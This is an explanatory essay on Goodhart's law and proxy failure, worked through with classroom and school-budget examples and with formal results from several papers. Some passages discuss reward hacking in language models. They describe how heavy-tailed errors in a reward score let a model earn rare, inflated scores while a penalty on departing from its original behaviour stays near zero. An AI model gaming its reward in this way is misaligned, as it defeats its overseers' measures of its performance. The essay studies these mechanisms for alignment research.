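# Goodhart's law in systems of many agents, and whether broad or fuzzy measures resist it

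## What Goodhart's law says, and what narrow, broad and fuzzy measures are

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once somebody uses it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist and former Bank of England adviser, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. People have since applied it to school tests, citation counts, police statistics and machine learning. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) calls the general phenomenon "proxy failure" and lists several older names for it, including goal displacement, the cobra effect and the McNamara fallacy.

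*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions in class learn more than the others, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Students now have a reason to ask questions whether or not they want the answers. They ask more questions, some of which take up class time that everyone could have used to learn, and the teacher can no longer identify the keen learners by who asks questions.

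An obvious response is to replace the count with a broader measure, or with one too vague to game. These descriptions cover several different ideas, and one may work even if another fails.

### Three statements under one name

Goodhart spoke at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, at a time when central banks had begun to steer inflation through whichever measure of the money supply had tracked it best. The tracking then failed worst for the measures they had picked. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. A statistical regularity is a relationship between two quantities that has held in past data. In the classroom example, it is the link between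 asking questions and learning, and the teacher can break it by putting pressure on it even if nobody is dishonest.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell focused on how people behave when social programmes are evaluated. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) he proposed that the more decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He counted these as two laws, and his police example illustrates both. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which made the rate misleading. The pressure could also distort the justice process, because a burglar could earn a lighter sentence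 by confessing to a long list of unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose fieldwork Campbell relied on, believed that many of those confessions were false.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. His neatest comparison came from Chicago, where people trusted the census and suspected the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while very little had depended on the census until recently.

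The wording most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She adapted it from a phrase of Keith Hoskin's in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the spread of audit through British universities. Her example was exam results. The more everyone expects a student to get a 2.1 (an upper second-class degree), the less a 2.1 distinguishes one student from another.

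Goodhart claims that a statistical relationship breaks down, Campbell that people corrupt an indicator and the work behind it, and Strathern that a measure stops being useful. Any of these can happen without the others. If every student asks exactly ten sensible questions, the count can't be used to tell students apart, though the class may have learned a great deal. If the questions are sincere but so numerous that the teacher never finishes the syllabus, the count may still track curiosity even though the course is ruined. A study that finds a weakening correlation between a target and the thing it stood for therefore supports Goodhart's and Strathern's claims, but it doesn't yet show that anyone is worse off.

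Taken literally, Strathern's sentence implies that every target is a bad idea. The writer Dan Davies points out in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* that Goodhart cannot have meant this, because Goodhart advised on the drafting of New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting.

Goodhart's law is closely related to the Lucas critique in economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules depend on the policy they live under, so a model fitted to behaviour under an old policy cannot forecast behaviour under a new one. Goodhart grants that his law has the same core, but adds that authorities who have set a target also like to show that they have hit it. To claim success, they may change their own conduct or ignore others' manipulation of the figures. Manheim thinks Campbell came first, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing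 Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say that he "arguably" did. Campbell's paper is dated December 1976, a year after Goodhart's Sydney paper, but he had presented a version of it in Hungary in May 1974.

### Goals, proxies and optimisation pressure

Manheim and Garrabrant define two functions on the possible states of a system. For a state s, the goal G(s) is a number for how much the person in charge wants that state, and the proxy M(s) is a number that person can observe. Nobody can act on G directly, so the person in charge selects on M, for example by accepting only states in which M(s) is at least some threshold c. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation causes the statistical relationship between G and M to collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that produce this effect, only one of which requires an agent whose aims differ from those of the person in charge.

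In the classroom, learning is the goal and the number of questions is the proxy. The proxy becomes a target when the teacher attaches marks to it. The teacher is the designer, who chooses the measure and acts on it. Each student is an agent, someone who affects the measure and has their own aims, such as a good grade or a quiet afternoon. Gaming is anything that raises the count without improving learning. Optimisation pressure is how hard anyone pushes the count upwards. It is slight if questions earn one mark in a hundred and heavy if they earn fifty. In the formal version, this pressure grows with the threshold c.

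When a class has thirty students instead of one, each student's choices affect the others. Questions use up shared lesson time, and if the teacher reserves the top marks for the three students who ask the most, a student who would rather listen has to ask as many or miss out on those marks. The marking rule is then a coordination mechanism, a set of rules that turns the separate choices of many agents into a joint outcome. Markets, funding rounds, rankings and regulations do the same on a larger scale.

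In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, Braganza (2018) argues that any competition meant to promote an abstract goal has to rely on imperfect proxies. Profit stands in for value to consumers, patient volume for a hospital's performance, and a journal's impact factor (a citation average) for scientific worth. On this view, competitors make the proxy a target by competing on it, even if no designer announces a target.

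### Why institutions choose narrow measures

A narrow measure is a precisely defined quantity that covers one or a few aspects of the goal. Narrow measures are popular, mostly for good reasons, even though they can work very badly.

Narrow measures are easy to compute. The physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed the h-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each, as "an easily computable index". Anyone with access to a citation database can find it by sorting a scientist's papers by citation count. Manheim thinks people chose it largely because the data were available. Sport NZ's *The trouble with performance measures* likewise complains that managers choose performance indicators because the data are easy to collect, not because the indicators capture quality.

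Outsiders can also check them. Public authorities have a greater duty to be fair than private firms do, as Manheim notes, and the law sometimes requires them to be transparent. Results under a contract also need to be measured quickly. A development impact bond pays investors according to the results of an aid programme, so the parties need a measure that they can fix in advance and read soon after the bond matures.

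Numerical measures also allow comparison across places. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies argues that once a system is too big for one manager to keep track of, running it without numerical reports gets steadily harder. A reader of that essay, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, adds that a numeric grade can be used across settings in a way that a deep analysis of one student's portfolio cannot. Users will accept a good deal of inaccuracy to be able to make such comparisons. Wonkhe's *What grade inflation panics miss about the real value of higher education* predicts that employers would resent losing the British degree class as a shorthand, even though they have complained for years that it misleads them.

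An exact count is hard to dispute. People who dislike each other can still agree that a student asked nine questions. If the teacher graded "contribution" instead, a student with a low mark might suspect favouritism, and would sometimes be right. Manheim warns that managers who can apply measures selectively may use them to disguise decisions they made for other reasons. Anyone who proposes a vaguer measure is asking the people being measured for trust, which is already scarce in many institutions.

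### Coverage, closeness and imprecision

**Coverage** is how many aspects of the goal a measure includes. For judging academics, Manheim suggests combining conference invitations and acceptances, funding, time spent on research and the number of papers in leading journals. The teacher could similarly grade on questions, attendance, homework, pages of notes and library loans, each with a published weight. That measure would be broad and exact, but every item is only a step towards learning, so a diligent student could get full marks without understanding anything.

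**Closeness** is how near a measure lies to the final outcome. Davies takes Goodhart's law to be about closeness, arguing that Goodhart's troubles came from steering by intermediate quantities and that the remedy is to target the outcome itself, even when an intermediate quantity is much easier to measure. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. Likewise, the number of smallpox infections remains a good sign of whether an eradication campaign is winning after the campaign has made it the target. This count is close to the goal without being broad or fuzzy, since it leaves out the rest of public health and has an exact definition.

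In his later essay Davies goes further and claims that direct measures of outputs "can't be gamed". That is too strong. As one of his readers replied, a campaign can count only the smallpox cases that somebody detects or reports, and an official can reduce that number by testing less or by frightening the people who file the reports. Davies would class this as inaccurate measurement and not as Goodhart's law. That is consistent with his definition, but the campaign would still have a misleading count.

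**Imprecision** is a property of a measure's rule. A measure is fuzzy when its rule is vague, undisclosed, randomised or left to human judgement. Manheim describes designers who keep a measure secret, choose it after the agents have acted, leave the weights uncertain, or use peer judgement. Suppose the teacher still counts only questions, but counts them in a single week that the students learn about only afterwards. This measure is fuzzy, but it has no more coverage or closeness than the old one.

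A teacher can grade by an exact rule hidden from the students, or by a judgement of "good participation", which is vague even to the teacher. Manheim expects people to work out a secret measure as they collect their rewards and infer what earned them, and recommends using it once and then changing it, as examiners do with test questions. Secrecy also works only if people understand the goal, since students who do not know the subject of a test cannot prepare for it. A judgement has no formula for students to discover, but the teacher may have favourites.

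Everyday talk doesn't distinguish between a measure's coverage, its closeness to the goal and its imprecision, and a reform can easily change all three at once. Suppose the teacher scraps the count and grades each student's "overall engagement and understanding" by eye. The new measure covers more, is closer to learning and has no exact rule. If the class then does better, any of the three changes could be the cause, so a school that copied only the vagueness might be copying a change that didn't help.

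### What the evidence has to settle

Each component added to widen a measure's coverage may bring effort back to a neglected part of the goal, or may only give agents one more thing to game. Campbell assumed that using several indicators, all admittedly imperfect, would ease the problem, but noted that V. F. Ridgway had doubted this in 1956. Manheim is closer to Campbell but adds that the components must not share a weakness. For example, testing children in five subjects instead of two does not prevent cheating if they can cheat on all five tests.

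Using a target close to the final outcome raises practical doubts, because final outcomes tend to arrive late and depend on much that the agent does not control. A teacher may care most about what the class remembers in ten years, but still has to hand in grades in June. The question is whether a target nearer the outcome reduces gaming enough to make up for feedback that is slower and depends more on luck.

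Whether imprecision helps a measure resist Goodhart's law depends on what agents do when they cannot see the rule. They may serve the goal itself, as Manheim hopes they will when measures are secret. They may also spread their effort thinly, give up, or focus on charming the judge. Competition could change whether any of the three properties helps, because a measure that resists gaming by one student may not resist gaming by thirty who copy each other's tricks.

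The target's own score rises with both honest improvement and gaming, so telling them apart requires an audit measure, which is a second measure of the same goal with no rewards attached. For example, a teacher could set a test in the last week of term and leave it out of the grade.

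## How a proxy fails even when no one games it

Suppose the test that didn't count toward the grade shows that the students who asked the most questions learned less than the teacher expected from their question counts. This could come from gaming, but it could also occur if every question was sincere.

Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, first named the four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and only one of them, adversarial Goodhart, needs an agent with aims of its own. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on a proxy also selects for the proxy's errors. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a range where the proxy and the goal are no longer related as they were. In causal Goodhart, the designer's own intervention breaks the connection between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant gave a toy model of each mechanism and noted that several often operate at once.

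### Selecting for luck

The model of regressional Goodhart is M = G + X, where M is the proxy, G is the goal and X is random noise. In an entrance exam, G would be a candidate's ability and X would be luck, meaning everything else that affected the mark on the day. If ability and luck are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a candidate with a mark of 3 is probably both able and lucky. Since ability and luck vary equally, each accounts for half of the mark on average, so the best estimate of this candidate's ability is 1.5.

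More generally, the best estimate is the mark multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)), the share of the variation in marks that comes from ability. Luck averages zero across all candidates, so the exam is unbiased, but luck averages 1.5 among those who scored 3.

A school should still admit the highest scorers, since a higher mark predicts higher ability, but expect less of them than their marks suggest. *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that calibration does much to correct regressional Goodhart. Estimates are calibrated when nobody could improve them by systematically lowering the high ones. But calibration comes from experience with similar scores, so it helps little with values the designer has rarely seen.

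The school could also set four exams and average them. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel. The variance of the error drops from 1 to 0.25, and an average of 3 predicts an ability of 3 / 1.25 = 2.4. But if a candidate who slept badly does badly on all four papers, so that any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance drops only to 0.625 and the prediction is about 1.85. Further exams would hardly help, because at that correlation no number of them could raise the prediction above 2.0, which two exams with independent errors would reach.

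Those figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because an average of 3 is much rarer than a single mark of 3. About 1 candidate in 59 reaches 3 on one exam, against about 1 in 270 on the average of four independent exams. A school with a fixed number of places should compare candidates of the same rank under each system. At 1 in 59, expected ability is 1.5 with one exam, 1.66 with four correlated exams, 1.9 with four independent ones and 2.1 with a perfect exam.

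Adding indicators reduces regressional Goodhart only to the extent that their errors are independent. An index of twenty indicators drawn from the same database may work little better than an index of two good ones.

### Whether prediction error counts as Goodhart's law

Some critics of Garrabrant's list object that regressional Goodhart is just ordinary prediction error. A mark of 3 predicted an ability of 1.5 before the school began selecting on marks, and it still does. The relationship between marks and ability has not collapsed, and the exam measures ability as well at the top of the range as in the middle. These critics would reserve Goodhart's name for losses beyond those expected from the measure's known imperfection.

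The correlation between marks and ability does weaken, however, from 0.71 across all the candidates to only about 0.30 among those with the top 1 per cent of marks. These candidates have nearly the same marks, so their marks are a poor guide to how they still differ in ability. The correlation collapses enough to fit Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect.

After selection, the proxy still works for prediction, as the critics say, but it is much worse for ranking, as the definition says. A school can use the same formula to estimate how able its intake is, but it has lost most of the information it needs to pick the best of its finalists for a scholarship. A weak correlation among the winners is therefore not, by itself, evidence that selection did any damage.

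### Leaving the familiar range

Manheim and Garrabrant describe model insufficiency as one of two forms of extremal Goodhart. The designer has learned a simplified relationship between the proxy and the goal that is roughly right in the range of the data and wrong outside it. They write the proxy as M = G + G′, where G is the goal and G′ is an error that stays small until selection pushes the system outside that range. Designers usually make this mistake by fitting a straight line to a curve.

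In a hypothetical class, q sincere questions per student produce q − q²/40 units of learning. A teacher who has never seen a student ask more than four questions sees a nearly straight line, with four questions producing 3.6 units. Extending that line, the teacher expects 36 units from forty questions. But learning peaks at 10 units with twenty questions and falls back to zero at forty, when no lesson time is left for anything else. Past twenty questions, learning falls as the count rises, whereas under regressional Goodhart it would still rise, but by less than the teacher hoped.

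In the other form, a change of regime, the designer has the right relationship for the observed range, but a different one applies beyond it. The toy model is G = M + x when M is at most some value a, and G = M + y when M is above a. An instrument for measuring wind speed may read too low in winds stronger than its design limit, so a reading near the limit can go with far more damage than the earlier data suggest. Sometimes the process itself changes. Wind speed varies with height in one way in the lowest layer of the atmosphere and in another way above it, so even perfect measurements near the ground will lead to wrong predictions for the upper air. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where strong optimisation pushes the models towards outputs barely covered by their automated evaluators' training data.

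### Breaking the link by acting on it

An engineer who uses a wind map to choose a site for one windmill is only selecting a location, but building hundreds of windmills there slows the wind and makes the map inaccurate. Manheim and Garrabrant use this example to show that causal Goodhart can occur even when a designer understands the system perfectly, because the action itself changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. They distinguish three cases of causal Goodhart by where the designer intervenes.

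A proxy can fail when the designer acts on a cause it shares with the goal. Suppose students' results on two tests both depend on a general skill at taking tests, plus separate errors that vary as much as the skill does. The two results then have a correlation of 0.5. If a teacher trains every student to the same maximum level of skill, only the errors still vary, and the correlation falls to zero. Results on both tests may have gone up, but the teacher can no longer use one test to see who needs help with the other, and further effort guided by it is likely to be misdirected.

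The designer may instead act on an intermediary, something the goal affects and that in turn affects the proxy. If understanding makes students confident, and confidence makes them ask questions, a course in public speaking will raise the number of questions without teaching the subject. Once every student is equally confident, the number of questions they ask is unrelated to how much they have learned.

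Metric manipulation is the crudest case. A teacher who designed the measure writes higher grades into the register, but students learn no more than before. The register becomes less informative as the teacher alters more grades, and is useless once all of them are altered.

A designer who overlooks a shared cause but doesn't intervene in anything faces a different problem. Suppose family income affects two test results and nothing else connects them. One result then predicts the other across a whole city, but not among families with the same income. An official who selects within a single neighbourhood, where incomes are similar, may find the proxy worthless. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as closer to extremal than to causal Goodhart.

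### When the errors have heavy tails

With normally distributed errors, stricter selection on the exam always brought more able candidates. That result depends on extreme errors being very rare. They are more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example. If ability is light-tailed and luck is heavy-tailed, a very high mark is most likely due to extreme luck, and the candidate who got it is probably about average in ability.

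*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for errors that are independent of the goal. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, then as the selection threshold rises, the goal's expected value among the selected options returns to its average over all options. The paper calls this catastrophic, but it means only that extreme selection does no better than a random pick. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

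The effect of stricter selection on a proxy depends on the shape of the tail of its error distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked through several shapes for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, stricter selection helps at first and then makes no difference. With power-law errors, whose probability falls only as a fixed power of their size, the expected value of the goal rises and then drops back towards its average without selection.

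During that drop, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the selected options. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, and under a power law, an error that exceeds a higher threshold tends to exceed it by more. If the threshold is 10 and the density of errors falls with the fourth power of their size, an option with a goal value of 0 that passes has an expected score of 15, while one with a goal value of 1 has an expected score of 14.5. Choosing the highest scorers therefore favours the worst of the options that passed.

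El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rough limit on selectivity. For thick-tailed errors, they suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal across all options. A correlation of 0.9 then allows a designer to keep about the top half, and 0.99 allows the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, their corresponding formula would let a designer with a correlation of 0.99 go to roughly the top one in 50 billion. A designer therefore can't work out how selective it is safe to be from a high correlation in past data alone. The strict limit doesn't always apply, because it comes from cases where the goal has a ceiling. When the goal also follows a power law, the damage may begin only at a selectivity of about one in four million, and if the goal's tail is heavier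 than the error's, the proxy becomes more reliable under selection.

Later work sorted these outcomes into regimes. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define them by what happens as the threshold on the proxy rises:

| Regime | Correlation of proxy and goal among selected options | Expected goal among selected options |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
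| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The entrance exam is "benign". These labels mean different things in different papers. In 2024, El-Mhamdi and Hoang called a near-zero correlation "weak" and a negative one "strong", so their case of an evenly spread goal with power-law errors is "strong" by the 2024 definition and "weak" by the 2025 one.

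Majka and El-Mhamdi also dropped the assumption that the errors are independent of the goal. With normal distributions, and a goal that varies more than the error, the expected goal still rises with the proxy, but at a different rate. For example, each extra point on the average of four independent exams predicts 0.8 extra points of ability if the error is uncorrelated with ability, 0.71 if their covariance is +0.25, and 1 if it is −0.25. With heavy tails, the expected goal can fall instead. In one example, where the largest errors tend to fall on the worst options, it falls toward zero, its lowest possible value, as the proxy threshold rises. With one choice of tail, doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by four.

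Selection can fail when the error depends on the goal, even if every error is normally distributed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normal with standard deviation 1. Options within one standard deviation of the average get a random error with standard deviation 2, and all other options get no error. An option outside that band scores 10 only if it is worth 10, which is far less likely than an option worth 1 getting an error of 9. Nearly all the top scorers therefore come from the middle band. Kwa and colleagues say the expected goal approaches 0 as selection gets harsher. It should approach 1, because options at the upper edge of the band need the smallest error to reach a high score, but they are still right that harsher selection stops helping.

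In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, so an ordinary check for bias would not reveal a problem. But the errors have the thickest tail for the worst options, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection on the proxy becomes stricter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to want whatever the algorithm has already shown. The measure was identical to the goal except for one number, which understated this drift. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting scored 56,539 on the goal, but the setting that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal. They admit that this is a toy model, but it suggests that feedback between an algorithm and its users could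 produce the dangerous kind of error.

Nobody can measure the goal directly, so nobody can inspect the tail of the error. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that developers of general-purpose AI can't locate the breaking point in advance and should limit optimisation as a matter of principle. They add that the strong regime is a plausible default, because human preferences leave so many ways for a proxy to be wrong. The theorems don't establish that much, because they cover only particular families of distributions, and a designer who can't see the tail doesn't know whether it is heavy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) more modestly recommends that designers validate a proxy under the pressure they intend to apply, and notes that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance.

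The case for limiting an agent's capabilities is better founded than the prediction of disaster. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless the designer has put an astronomical amount of information into the proxy. It also shows that if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, even a modest amount of information is enough for some proxy that improves on the present. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

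The kind of limit also matters. Developers often restrain a language model during training by penalising it for departing from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors in the score can make this penalty ineffective. A model can behave as before almost all the time but very occasionally produce an answer that is mistakenly given an enormous score, which greatly raises its average while the penalty stays near zero. Capping the score would prevent this, but it would also remove useful information where extremes are part of the goal. For example, capped rewards would give a trading program no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

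### What coverage, closeness and imprecision change

For regressional Goodhart, a measure's closeness to the goal depends on how much error separates the two. If two intermediate steps each add an error as variable as the goal, a score of 3 predicts a goal value of only 1.0, and removing one step raises the prediction to 1.5. But luck can also affect an outcome. What a class remembers in ten years is closer to the teacher's goal than a June exam, but it also depends on ten years of other events. Imprecision doesn't help, because it adds error. A judge whose moods add one more unit of variance to the entrance exam lowers the prediction from 1.5 to 1.0. Secrecy doesn't help either, because nobody is reacting to the rule. Manheim treats finding a measure closer to the goal and preventing gaming as distinct problems, and secrecy bears only on gaming.

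A broader measure holds up better at the extremes if its components fail at different points. Ten wind gauges of the same design all read low above the same speed, but a survey of damaged roofs would not. Averaging is a weak defence, because, as *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* points out, a weighted mixture of imperfect proxies is itself an imperfect proxy. Under strong optimisation, the best total may come from sacrificing one component to raise the others, and a component with less than half the weight is not guaranteed to survive, even if it is the correct one. Measuring something closer to the goal removes relationships that a designer would otherwise have to extrapolate, leaving only the instrument's range to worry about. Randomness can also help, in a way that vague wording does not, by keeping choices closer to familiar cases. A designer using quantilisation, for example, picks at random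 from the best tenth of options instead of always taking the top score.

Closeness helps most against causal Goodhart, since a designer who acts on the outcome itself has no indirect link to break, though an official can still falsify the record. Whether coverage and randomness help is disputed. In a comment on the same essay, Manheim argues that mixing several metrics, or choosing among them at random, protects a designer who has mistaken a correlate of the goal for a cause, because an action that advances the goal should raise most of the metrics, while one that only moves a correlate should raise few. The essay's author replies that a mixture doesn't generally push an optimiser to satisfy every component, and that the optimiser may do best by raising one and ignoring the rest. Manheim's defence therefore works only if at least some of the metrics depend on the goal itself, and a designer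 can't be sure of that without knowing a good deal about what causes what. A commenter on *subsystem alignment* says that causal mistakes and bad models persist until somebody finds the correct model.

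## What happens to the things a measure leaves out

A mixture of metrics can protect only what at least one of them measures. Suppose a school wants its pupils to do well in reading, maths and music, but its published score covers only reading, or only reading and maths. Music competes with the scored subjects for staff, money and hours but adds nothing to the score.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out what a strong optimiser does to a feature that the measure leaves out. The paper is about a person who instructs a robot and can't list everything that matters, but its model fits any designer who rewards only part of a goal.

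### Why full optimisation strips the omitted features

In the model, a state of the world is a list of n features, and the value of the goal rises with each of them. The proxy depends on only k of the features (k < n) and rises with each of those. Every feature uses some of a fixed supply of resources, and a state is feasible only if its total use stays within that supply. Each feature has a lowest possible value.

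The main theorem is that if optimisation settles at a state where the proxy is as high as the budget allows, every omitted feature is at its lowest value. Suppose the school's score is at its maximum and there is still some music left. The school could cut a little music without changing the score, which doesn't depend on music, and spend the savings on reading, which would raise the score. So the score wasn't at its maximum. The same argument works for any amount of music, so the score can only be at its maximum when no music is left.

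The proof doesn't require anyone to be hostile to music. The philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that it doesn't require the covered features to be valuable either. It therefore applies to a designer who wants one thing but rewards another because the two have moved together in the past. Fully optimising what is rewarded pushes what the designer wants to its minimum, and the correlation breaks down.

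The theorem relies mainly on the assumption that every feature uses up resources on balance. If music lessons made pupils better readers, cutting them might lower the score, and even a school that cared only about the score would keep some. The theorem applies to whatever part of a feature uses more resources than it saves in this way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The goal is to maximise the sum of the four scores, but users' limited attention limits the sum of the squared scores to 100. The best possible system scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. One that maximises only revenue and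 engagement quality ends at about 7.1 on each and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1. In the simulation, the total rose, levelled off and then fell, whichever two features the system maximised.

### Three subjects and one budget

Neth uses an example with two features, which extends easily to the school's three. Let x, y and z be the levels of reading, maths and music. None can go below zero, the goal is x + y + z, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y + 2^z to be at most 20. Each extra point in a subject doubles the amount of the budget that subject uses, so excelling in one subject uses more of the budget than being decent in all three.

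| Score the school maximises | Reading, maths, music at the end | Total | Change from a start of 2.5 each | Change from a start of 2 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three subjects | 2.7, 2.7, 2.7 | 8.2 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Reading and maths | 3.2, 3.2, 0 | 6.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Reading | 4.2, 0, 0 | 4.2 | −3.3 | −1.8 |

If a school starts with 2.5 in every subject, its total is 7.5, and maximising either of the narrow scores would lower that total. If it starts with 2 in every subject, maximising the two-subject score raises its total slightly, even though it loses all its music. So losing the omitted features doesn't always lower the total, and a designer can't tell from the theorem alone whether it will.

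### When the result is worse than doing nothing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to supply the missing condition, which Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of value, the states that are at least that good and achievable with the available resources form a compact set, ignoring the features' lower limits. A set is compact, roughly, if it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Anyone who keeps pushing the world in one direction must therefore eventually exceed the available resources or make things worse than that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy can end arbitrarily badly exactly when Compactness holds.

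The school satisfies Compactness. If maths and music could fall to −10 instead of stopping at zero, the reading score would rise by only another 0.15, but the total would drop from 4.2 to −15.7. The optimiser would still make that trade, because the score doesn't cover maths or music.

Neth thinks this condition is too weak, because real features may have a floor that limits the damage, as in the school that started with 2 in each subject and gained from the two-subject score. Neth also thinks it is too strong, because it excludes any goal whose value has a lower limit. For example, Neth passes the total through a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Every state keeps its place in the ranking and the proxy fails just as before, but Compactness no longer holds. Some philosophers separately want limits on value because unlimited values cause trouble in decisions under uncertainty.

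Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that is best for the goal, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state that reduces that feature to its minimum is worse than the present one.

Combined with the theorem, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy never reaches the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it ends in a state worse than the starting point. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best, so neither needs exact numbers for value.

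A designer would want to check Actual Balance, but the condition assumes much of what it is supposed to explain. Someone who believes that no gain in reading and maths could make up for losing all the music has already accepted most of the conclusion. Neth defends the condition as plausible for features that matter a lot, using the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. More papers might make up for each being slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for none of them having any significance.

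The condition also misses some failures. It doesn't hold in the school that starts with 2 in each subject, because a state with no music can still be worth 6.5, but maximising reading alone lowers the total from 6 to 4.2. Actual Balance covers the loss of one omitted feature at a time, while the optimiser strips all of them. A measure that leaves out several things can therefore do more damage than examining each omission separately would suggest.

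### Neth's dilemma about broad and narrow measures

Neth argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to act by maximising something. A utility function that is broad, in the sense that it covers many features, might capture what people value, but nobody can write it down. People can write down a narrow one, such as income, but it fails when they maximise it. Neth applies the argument to cost-benefit analysis, to effective altruism and to policies aimed only at raising GDP.

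In decision theory, if a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, some utility function represents them. A person who stays consistent therefore maximises that function without writing it down. Neth replies that this doesn't solve the problem of what a measure leaves out, because consistency puts no limit on what someone wants. For example, an AI system could satisfy every axiom of decision theory and still kill everyone.

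A designer who lists every feature and guesses how much each one matters may still not escape the dilemma. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows this with proxies that rise with every feature the goal depends on but trade the features off at the wrong rates. If the school's score gives reading eight times the weight of each other subject, the school ends with 4 in reading and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 6. That is worse than the 6.5 it would get if the score left music out and weighted the other two equally. If reading has a weight of 18 and the other subjects 1 each, the school ends with the same result as under the reading-only score.

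Cross and colleagues prove that such a proxy can end at a value as low as that of any efficient state, meaning a state in which no feature can rise unless another falls. They show that bad proxies of this kind exist, but they don't show that designers are likely to choose them. Modest errors in the weights may do little harm. If the school gives reading twice the weight of the others, it still ends with a total of 8.0. A designer who includes every feature and gets the weights roughly right achieves most of what a perfect measure would give.

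Imprecision about what will be measured can sometimes substitute for measuring everything. Suppose the authorities can test only one subject, and announce that they will draw it at random at the end of the year. A school that maximises its expected score then gives equal weight to all three subjects and ends at 8.2. But this protects music only if music is in the draw. Keeping the choice between reading and maths secret would not protect it, and a vague standard of "excellence" would do so only if the judges noticed that the school had stopped teaching music.

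### Changing the proxy, adding proxies and stopping early

The most ambitious remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the improvement in the goal from each extra unit of resources used on that feature. At every step, the designer rewards only the most and least sensitive features and holds the rest fixed. This leads to the best feasible state under some further assumptions about how the goal and resource use vary with the features.

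Changing which subjects the score covers, never more than two at a time, quickly raises the school's total. A reading-only score leaves the school with 4.2 in reading and nothing else, and at that point a unit of budget achieves 18 times as much in maths as in reading. Scoring reading and maths raises the total to 6.5. Scoring reading and music next, while maths stays fixed, raises it to 8.0, and a third round, on reading and maths again, raises it to 8.2.

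Neth objects that this assumes the original problem is already solved. To know which features to reward next, the designer has to measure all of them and know how much each contributes to the goal, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Freezing the other features is also hard if nobody can measure them. Neth is right about features that are impossible to measure, but less convincing about those that are only expensive to measure, since an inspectorate that can't afford to examine every subject every year may still be able to examine them in rotation.

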